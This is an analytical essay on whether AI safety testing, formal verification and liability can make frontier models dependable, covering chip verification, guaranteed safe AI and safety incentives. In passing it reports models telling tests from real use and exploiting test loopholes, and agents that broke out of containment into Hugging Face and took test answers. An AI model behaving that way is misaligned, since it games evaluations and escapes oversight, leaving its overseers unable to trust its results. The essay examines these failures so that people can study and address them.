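In February 2026, more than a hundred experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reached a similar view in the second International AI Safety Report. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, and they concluded that dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release.

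### Realistic tests take time

More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes one of the most realistic so far. Developers often use written questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and models do well on these. Hong's team wanted to know whether this knowledge would help an inexperienced person in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. Some novices could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet.

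About 5 percent of the people with AI and about 7 percent of those without it completed the core set of tasks, a difference well within chance. This result suggested that high scores on written questions had exaggerated the danger.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it may look, however. So few people finished that it could have missed a fairly large effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and when the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered the novices a little or helped them a great deal.

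The trial also measured models from mid-2025. By the time the results came out in February 2026, the firms had newer ones, and by December the tested models were more than a year old. The researchers could hardly have avoided this, since people need weeks to learn laboratory work. A written test takes an afternoon, but its results are less useful.

AISI tracks how quickly AI models improve at cybersecurity by measuring the length of the tasks they can complete with 80 percent reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow to about 2.4 times its starting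 value during a six-month test. AISI's work on Zero Energy took five months, slightly longer than one doubling.

Developers can allow for this by setting the threshold for extra safeguards well below the level that would be dangerous, so that a test six months out of date may still give warning in time. But to decide how far below, they have to guess at future progress, which means relying on the kind of forecast that Huang distrusted.

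### Aviation and medicine also do without proof

People impatient with the warnings can reasonably reply that nobody has proved airliners or medicines safe to the standard the arithmetic seems to require, yet most of us use both without worrying. Gyges mentions airlines and pharmacists as examples of ordinary supervision that works.

The reply is right about the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidance on certifying software for civil airliners, which set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a more general safety standard, also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing. *Design for Validation* reports that when British regulators certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on software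 to fly, their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify everything they would have liked to about the software. The A320 became one of the most widely used airliners in the world.

It would be unreasonable to demand that firms prove their models safe by testing before anyone may use them, because hardly any complex technology would meet that standard. But regulators and engineers in other fields do several things to make up for the missing proof, and AI firms don't yet do all of them.

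Designers of safety-critical systems limit how much depends on the software. British guidelines for nuclear power told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. If a plant needed to be safer than that, the designers had to add separate safety systems. An AI firm or its customers can follow the same principle by requiring a person's approval before an agent moves money or deletes records. But people want agents because agents can work unsupervised. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same temptation in 1993, when designers used software to make products do more instead of making them more reliable.

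A second AI model that monitors the first is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, both will fail only once in a million. But in experiments, programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two models trained on similar data probably share more blind spots than two teams of programmers do.

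Aviation engineers also prefer to change a trusted design a little at a time, so that years of experience with the old version are evidence about the new one. Frontier models change too much and too often for this. A new version can also reach hundreds of millions of people within days, whereas airlines receive new aircraft over years.

Medicine has the closest parallel to the 3/n calculation. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect one patient in 1,000. Regulators may approve the drug anyway, because the people who take the risk are mostly the people who benefit. They also require the manufacturer to list known side effects and to report new ones after the drug goes on sale, since some will appear only when millions of people take it. Patients and doctors can then watch for trouble. The comparison supports releasing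 AI models on incomplete evidence, but only if firms disclose enough for users to watch for trouble too.

AISI's account of Zero Energy is a fair example of such disclosure. AISI reports the number of runs and states that the safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. A company's security staff can use these details to judge roughly how worried to be. The National Cyber Security Centre also told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. In this case the testing led directly to a public warning, and the warning was more useful because it was based on a test.

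## Whether chip verification and mathematical proof carry over to AI models

The 80/20 split that Huang recommends to AI firms comes from chip design, an industry with decades of practice in checking complicated products before selling them. For some parts of a chip, engineers can prove that the design gives the right answer for every possible input, so they don't have to estimate a failure rate from a sample of tests. If AI firms could prove the same about a whole model, most of the difficulties with testing would disappear.

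### How engineers verify a chip

A software firm can patch a mistake overnight, but a chipmaker has to manufacture the chip again, which takes months. Engineers therefore try to find the mistakes while the chip is still a design on a computer. For the part of a processor that divides numbers, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Architects write a specification. For division, a published standard fixes the right answer for every pair of numbers, down to the last digit.
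2. Designers describe a circuit in a hardware language, which is a kind of code for wiring.
3. Verification engineers simulate the circuit, give it huge numbers of divisions to do, and compare its answers with those of a separate program they trust.
4. They measure coverage, the share of the design and of a list of planned situations that the tests have exercised. If no test has yet divided by zero, the coverage report shows the gap and someone writes that test.
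5. They write down rules that the circuit must never break, such as "every request gets exactly one answer", and use software to prove some of them for all inputs. This works best on small parts of the chip.
6. They load the whole design onto special hardware that imitates the finished chip, and run real software on it.
7. A factory makes the first chips, called first silicon, and the engineers test them in a laboratory. If they find a serious fault, they correct the design and pay for another round.

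Intel's Pentium processor showed in 1994 how easily testing can miss a fault. A table that the chip used for division was missing a few entries, so a few answers came out slightly wrong. Intel estimated that this happened in about one in nine billion random divisions, so a billion random tests would have had only about a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found it while doing calculations with prime numbers. Intel had found it too, but had not told its customers. After a public outcry, Intel offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. It later made much more use of formal proof for arithmetic, where proof works well because mathematics determines the right answer.

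### The industry's record

Siemens, which sells verification software, regularly surveys chip engineers with the Wilson Research Group. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents working on chips of this kind said their first silicon was a success. The figure had stayed between 30 and 33 percent for years, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, before falling to 24 percent in the 2022 survey and 14.4 percent in 2024. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) called the 2024 figure the lowest in two decades.

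In 2024 the researchers changed how they recruited participants, so part of the earlier fall may come from asking different people. The fall since 2024 is better evidence, because the two latest surveys recruited participants the same way. Even so, many of the 2026 participants worked on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

These failures did not come from neglect. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that verification takes about half of project time. Huang's figure for Nvidia is well above that, although he was talking about effort rather than time.

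A faulty first chip is not a disaster, because engineers find the fault in the laboratory and customers receive a later version. But a large verification budget does not by itself guarantee a correct first chip. Most chip projects spend heavily on checking and work from detailed specifications, yet still have to manufacture a corrected version.

Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, warns that the study does not establish why the success rate fell. He suspects the problem itself has changed, because chips now run more software and must meet more safety and security requirements. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail when its parts interact in real use, even if every block is correct, every planned test is complete and every formal check has passed. If Foster is right, verification is getting harder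 as chips become more like the large, open-ended systems that AI firms build.

### What a trained model lacks

An engineer can check a chip's division against the correct answer, but nobody can check a model's advice that way when someone asks it whether to leave a job or how to word a difficult letter. Nobody can list every situation the model will meet either, so a tester can report that it passed every test on a list, but not what share of real situations the list covers.

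Chip engineers also work with parts that people designed to be understood. The divider and the memory controller each have their own specification and a few agreed connections, so a team can verify one without the other and knows which part to change when it finds a fault. Training an AI model does not produce parts like these. Researchers can sometimes work out what a group of numbers inside a model does, but developers usually correct a model by training it further, not by replacing a part.

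A divider also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but developers cannot assume this of a model that may recognise a test. Testing a faulty divider does no harm outside the laboratory, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage during testing. An AI firm therefore cannot always count on discovering mistakes safely in its laboratory.

Some chip verification practices carry over to AI models. An AI firm can employ verification engineers who did not build the model, write the test plan before training starts, and treat an untested situation as a gap to fill. Chip firms have also prospered while spending half their project time on checking. Huang's comparison is therefore a reasonable argument for a bigger testing budget, but a much weaker one for expecting that budget to make a model as dependable as a finished chip.

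### What a proof covers

Formal verification covers every possible input instead of testing a sample. Suppose a program has ten memory slots, numbered 0 to 9, and copies a user's text into them one character at a time. Writing to slot 10 would overwrite something else in the computer's memory, and attackers have used such mistakes for decades to take over machines. The program keeps a counter that starts at 0. Before each write, it checks that the counter is below 10 and stops if it isn't. Otherwise, it writes to the slot with that number and adds 1 to the counter.

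The proof is short. The counter starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative. The program writes only after checking that the counter is below 10. Every write therefore goes to a slot from 0 to 9, whatever the user types. If the programmer had typed "at most 10" instead of "below 10", the proof would fail at the value 10, but a tester who tried only short texts would have missed the error.

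This proof covers every possible text but only one property, so it would still be valid if the program copied the text backwards or put a password where anyone could read it.

Engineers have proved far more than this about real software. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. It was among the verified components in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that these components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But proofs like these have always needed a great deal of skilled labour, and disproportionately more for larger systems. They also assume that the hardware works as described, and attackers have broken some formally verified systems by interfering with the chips.

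### What engineers have proved about neural networks

Modern AI models all contain neural networks, which are programs made of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron adds up its inputs and either passes the total on or outputs zero, so a proof has to cover two cases for every neuron. A network of 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

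Some methods can rule out most of the combinations without trying them. In 2017 a team at Stanford proved several properties of 300-neuron networks meant to help aircraft avoid collisions. For nearly all of these networks, the team showed that when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching, the network would never report that there was no conflict.

Work on larger networks has mostly concerned local robustness. To prove it, researchers take one picture, say of a stop sign, and show that no change smaller than a set amount can make the network label it differently. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview, says that such proofs reach networks of up to about a million neurons in specialised cases, though this figure is rough. Each proof covers only small changes to the chosen picture, so a photograph of a different stop sign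 needs its own proof.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a very small language model, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is much too large for formal tools to verify usefully. He adds that if researchers simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact, their conclusions will not apply to the real model. Steve Omohundro, one of the strongest advocates of formal methods in AI safety, agrees that direct proofs about transformers, the design behind today's language models, are unlikely to be practical.

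Better tools may raise the size limit. But researchers can state local robustness exactly only because "the same label" has an exact meaning. Changing one word in a question to a chatbot may rightly change the whole answer, so "the same answer to a similar question" is not a desirable property.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Omohundro and sixteen others proposed a way around this problem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest leaving the model as opaque as it is and checking its output before that output can affect anything. Their system needs three components:

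- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model.

In an electricity grid, for example, the AI proposes a plan for switching power between lines. The world model contains the equations for how current flows and a range for how much electricity customers might use. The specification sets a maximum load for each line. A gatekeeper, which can be a small, simple program, carries out the plan only if it comes with a valid proof that no line will exceed its maximum at any level of use in that range. If sensors later show the grid behaving in a way the world model did not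 allow for, a simpler backup controller takes over.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4 percent a decade once engineers understood the theory. They think testing alone cannot bring a similar improvement in AI. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

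Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the most detailed criticism, mainly objects that people can prove things about symbols but not about the world. Engineers formally verified software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only faults in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Even if proof had removed all the software risk, roughly 40 percent of the missions would still have failed.

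Dickson also doubts that anyone could build world models good enough for the dangers that matter most. He argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the body's roughly 36 trillion cells for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model does not have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, scientists need only check whether any of its proteins could let it into a human cell. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but nothing that passed it could infect anyone. In Omohundro's simpler version, a safety board draws up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the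 gatekeeper stops a DNA-making machine from producing anything else.

These are good replies, and they show that Dickson attacked a more ambitious project than some of the authors had in mind. But they also narrow the question. A proof about Omohundro's machine shows that it keeps to the list, but people still have to decide which sequences are safe enough to put on it. Hatfield-Dodds makes this complaint about the whole approach, saying that the world model has not solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Ammann would answer that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that hers are at least written down where others can check them.

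Errors in a world model also add up over the steps of a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps proved safe using the model will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 90 percent for a plan of 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for one of 10,000. Ammann therefore suggests verifying short stretches at a time, with a backup ready. This suits a power grid better than an agent that works alone for a week on a task nobody has modelled.

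### The specification problem

The specification is the hardest component to supply, as Dalrymple and colleagues admit. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on countless facts about their life, so the world model would have to include those facts too. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

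A developer might settle for a rule that is easier to check, such as "never name a poison". A capable model under pressure to be helpful could describe the poison without naming it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people or machines aim at it. The rule has to be more exact when the system is better at finding ways to reach its objective.

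Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well. This is a large concession, since the systems behind the 2026 dispute were general-purpose agents built on language models.

Dickson points out that even with a perfect proof, someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system the proof covers. Ammann still listed this among the problems to solve in 2026. Outsiders would need inspectors, or secure hardware that reports what it is running, before they could rely on a firm's published proof.

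### What AI-written proofs have changed

Proofs take much less effort to produce than they did when the critics wrote. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that in September 2026 dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to write a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

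The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17-million-line proof the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Nobody had to read the whole proof, which would take a person more than six months at one line a second without a break. Two of the checking programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, so people don't need to trust the AI that helped to write this one.

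The same method works on software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved it correct. The central theorem, which takes only a few lines, is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, returns the original. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, had AI write both the specifications and the proofs for three existing programs. This effort produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

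These results change the cost of verifying the software around a model. ARIA, the British government agency that funds the main research programme on guaranteed safe AI, has accordingly moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents produce verified software and systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who was running the programme, explains that ordinary AI models were improving too fast to make training special ones worthwhile. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. By May 2026, Ammann had also concluded that governments were less likely to agree in time on putting gatekeepers around powerful AI, and the programme turned to making society more resilient.

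As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more, because it becomes the main thing people still have to check. For example, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem about zlib, because decompressing would return the original and the theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller. The real program does compress files, and it passed ordinary tests, but someone who read only the word "proved" might assume that the proof also covered the reduction in size.

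Even mathematicians can get a specification slightly wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that anyone who wants to trust the shorter, 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof has to read about twenty lines of statements and assumptions, and that no computer can check whether those lines mean what mathematicians mean. The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero. This function has no value at the number 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns it a value there.

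When the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, two colleagues noticed that he had not excluded the point s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean assigns it a value. The omission did no harm because that value happens to be about −0.977. If it had been 0, Loeffler and Stoll write in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), the statement would have been "trivially false" and would not have been the Riemann hypothesis.

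Mathematicians have studied the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and agree on exactly what it means. Nobody has a similarly precise and agreed statement of harmless behaviour for an AI to prove.

### What engineers can verify today

The answer depends on which part of an AI system they look at.

| Component | A property to prove | Prospects in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox or firewall around a model | No program inside can send data to an address that is not on a list | Good for small, well-defined software, and getting cheaper |
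| The check on an agent's actions | No payment above $500 goes out without a person's approval | Good, provided every payment has to pass through the check |
| Code that a model writes | The code does what its written specification requires | Good where someone can write the specification and check it |
| A small neural network that controls a machine | The machine stays within set limits | Possible where engineers have a sound model of the machine |
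| A frontier model | It never deceives its users or helps them to do serious harm | None at present, for lack of a specification and because of its size |

The first three rows describe valuable work that AI firms could start now, and it fits Huang's argument well. A verified sandbox would have helped with the containment fault he saw in the Hugging Face breach, since agents cannot escape through a flaw that the proof has ruled out. But they could still get out through a connection that the specification permits or a part that nobody verified, and they could benefit from a setup mistake like the configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy test.

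Proof helps much less with alignment. OpenAI could have forbidden its agents to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers, but only if someone had thought of that beforehand. The general rule "do not cheat" would have covered it, but nobody knows how to express that rule as a formula that a verifier can check.

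## Whether firms would pay for enough safety work without public pressure

Engineers already know how to build better sandboxes, monitoring and checks on agents' actions, but a firm has to pay for this work and hold back its products until it is done. Huang trusted firms to do this, and he was right that a company can always delay a release. Its decision depends on what it would lose by waiting and what would happen to it if it released the product anyway.

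### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms are about to release rival models, and each can either test its model thoroughly or ship it untested. If both test, customers trust the products and each firm earns $3 billion. If only one tests, the other reaches customers first and earns $4 billion, while the firm that tested earns nothing. If both ship untested, faults drive many customers away and each firm earns $1 billion.

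| | B tests | B ships untested |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| A ships untested | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B tests, A earns 4 by shipping and 3 by testing. If B ships, A earns 1 by shipping and nothing by testing. A therefore earns 1 more by shipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both ship and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. This happens even though both firms have the agency Huang said they had and neither is especially reckless.

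A large enough penalty for shipping untested makes testing the better choice. With a penalty of 0.5, shipping untested still wins, by 3.5 to 3 if the other firm tests and by 0.5 to 0 if it doesn't. With a penalty of 2, testing wins, by 3 to 2 or by 0 to −1. Any penalty above 1 is enough, and it doesn't have to be certain, because a 10 percent chance of losing 20 is also an expected loss of 2.

These numbers are invented, and different ones could change the result. If customers avoided untested models, a firm that skipped testing while the other tested might earn only 2, and then each firm would test as long as it expected the other to. Carmakers may face similar incentives, since buyers can look up crash-test results. Amodei's hope for a "race to the top" also rests on such incentives. But they require customers to know which models firms have tested properly, and customers usually don't.

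The frontier firms talk as if they were playing the first game. In an essay quoted on the legal site Lawfare, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own when a model came close to a danger threshold, and some of them cited what competitors might do. A firm that kept such a pledge while its competitors continued would get the 0 in the table. However, a firm that merely wanted to escape an expensive promise would also blame its competitors, so this explanation is only moderate evidence about the real payoffs.

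### Liability as the penalty

Huang answered that the law supplies the penalty, telling Klein, "I mean, the liability's incredible." Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that a firm that will have to pay for harm has a direct financial reason to look for risks and test for them before release. This reasoning is sound for harms of ordinary size. A firm that expects a fault to cost it $2 billion in damages should be willing to spend $100 million on finding the fault first.

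Liability may not lead a firm to pay for enough safety work when the potential harm exceeds the firm's value. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a firm worth $500 billion can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. Spending $2 billion to remove the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the firm's shareholders more than it saved them. The executives might pay for it anyway, since they would have to live through the disaster too.

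Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people in this position tend to take too little care. They also have little reason to buy insurance, because much of it would cover losses they would never have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, cites studies that found strong evidence of the same effect among polluters.

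Huang also mentioned criminal liability. Executives fear prison whether or not their firm can pay damages. But prosecutors generally have to prove a guilty state of mind, which is hard when a firm has followed the customs of its industry.

Civil courts have a similar difficulty. Under negligence law, a victim must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Donald Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for these cases if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. A firm that took the same precautions as its competitors might owe nothing for harm that occurred anyway.

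Strict liability would close this gap, because a firm would pay for the harm it caused whether or not it had been careless. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable for anyone the tiger hurts. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that American courts already have a suitable category. They apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, that stay dangerous however carefully people do them.

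Kahn thinks strict liability has serious drawbacks. It might not work, it could discourage firms from releasing open models, and it might push AI firms into their customers' lines of business. He presumably means that a firm liable for whatever its customers do with a model may prefer to offer the service itself.

Even strict liability would have imposed only a small penalty for the July breach, because the damage was small. A victim also has to be willing to sue. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, according to TechSpot, and a subsidiary might hesitate to sue one of its parent's biggest customers.

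### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes that courts make firms pay for this risk in advance, through punitive damages added to a victim's compensation. Courts would award these damages after a near miss, meaning an accident small enough to compensate but caused by the same sort of failure that could cause a catastrophe.

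In the example above, the firm bears $0.5 billion of an expected $10 billion loss and can ignore the other $9.5 billion. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 5 percent chance of causing a near miss. If the court adds $190 billion to the damages for the near miss, the firm's expected loss rises by 5 percent of that, or $9.5 billion, which gives it a reason to pay for the $2 billion precaution.

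| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | Can a $500 billion firm pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $95 billion | Yes |
| 5% | $190 billion | Yes |
| 1.9% | $500 billion | Only just |
| 1% | $950 billion | No |

Weil's method fails if near misses are rare. In this example, it works only if a near miss is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that his method will not reduce a danger that is unlikely to produce warning shots. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be such a danger.

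*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) raises four objections to using punitive damages in this way. The approach has no precedent and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Courts may struggle to find small harms that are linked to the catastrophic ones. Courts' estimates of that link would be improvised and would vary a lot from case to case. And because the signal to firms would be so indirect, they might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than good safety engineers.

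Weil's plan faces a large constitutional objection. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely satisfy due process. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, that guideline would allow less than $100 million in punitive damages, whereas the example requires $190 billion. Weil knows that his plan needs a change in the law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he names the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main shortcomings of current law. He repeats the view that current law is inadequate in the title of his latest article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). So Weil, one of the strongest academic supporters of liability, disagrees with Huang's claim that the authorities need only apply existing laws.

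Another objection is that firms might learn to prevent near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For instance, a firm could stop its agents from breaking into companies that would notice and complain. Weil grants this and wants damages to depend heavily on whether the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. That is the right test, but it requires the court to make another estimate.

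The size of the damages also depends on the court's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the court in the example put that chance at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the damages for the near miss would fall from $190 billion to $19 billion. Huang wanted the law to concentrate on actual harm and disliked numerical estimates of doom. But liability can deter harms that would bankrupt the firm only if somebody makes such an estimate.

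Insurance can also make firms pay for the risk of an accident before one happens. Besides strict liability and punitive damages, Weil wants firms to carry more liability insurance as their models' capabilities become more dangerous, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurers will charge careless firms more, and firms pay the premium every year, whether or not there is an accident. The government has to make the insurance compulsory, because a firm that couldn't pay the damages anyway would rather not buy it.

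Private insurers can go bankrupt too, so Trout would have the government act as the insurer and charge developers a fee for each large training run. To set the fee, officials would ask independent experts and the developers themselves how likely various disasters were. A payment rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy. Officials could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Each developer would then gain by reporting its rivals' risks honestly, so the same competition that leads firms to ship too early would help expose the danger. The scheme is ingenious, but Trout admits it needs more testing.

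Kevin Frazier, a researcher at the University of Texas, thinks a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, and he favours a federal moratorium on them. Weil (2025) answers in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium would leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier is probably right that liability and compulsory insurance would burden small firms more than large ones. But small firms have the fewest assets to lose, so ordinary liability gives them the least reason to be careful.

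### What the firms spend on safety

The lack of a penalty would matter less if firms already spent enough on safety, but there are few reliable figures on what they spend. In April 2025 CBS News asked leading AI laboratories what share of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number. In September 2026 Huang, a supplier, estimated that most laboratories put about 20 percent of their effort into verification, but he was talking about effort in general.

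A firm's spending on safety is also hard to measure. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a firm can count the cost as either safety or product development, and one that wants to look responsible will call it safety.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues, calls on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Huang, who is on the less worried side of the dispute, recommends a share more than twice as high, 80 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Huang's includes checking that a product works at all. But if his figure of 20 percent for the firms' current share is roughly right, they fall short of both recommendations.

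Weil points out in *The limits of liability* that firms have a reason to underspend on research in particular, because rivals can copy a better way to align models without paying for it. The firm that discovers it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Liability does not fix this, so Weil suggests prizes and public subsidies. Trout would use the fees from his insurance scheme to match what developers contribute to shared safety research.

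In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It publicly pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spread over four years. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk as the firm bought more chips. If the firm's computing power had grown tenfold, the same amount would have been 2 percent of the total.

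OpenAI soon broke its promise of computing power for its safety team. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and the firm broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. The failure embarrassed OpenAI because the promise was public, but nobody outside could check the figures along the way or make the firm keep its promise.

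Without spending figures, outsiders have to judge firms by their practices. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ for preventing catastrophe. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which suggests that at least one large developer was spending very little on safety.

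The institute is not a neutral grader, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. Firms earn points for governance and openness as well as for testing. The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades describe the firms as they were before the July breach.

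### When rivals agree to wait

In the game, both firms would sign a contract to test, because each would then earn 3 instead of 1. Competition law may prevent such a contract. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (xAI's current name in the case) and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent subscribers across the country.

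*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the firms agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs say this happened mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly welcomed it that day. They trace the coordination back to the employees' letter in July. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less than it would have been if the firms had competed.

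The plaintiffs would not mind if each firm decided by itself to slow down. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the firms "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their position is very close to Huang's and has the same weakness, because in the first game a firm that restrains itself alone earns nothing. The plaintiffs also think AI could do harm. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the largest companies governed its safety.

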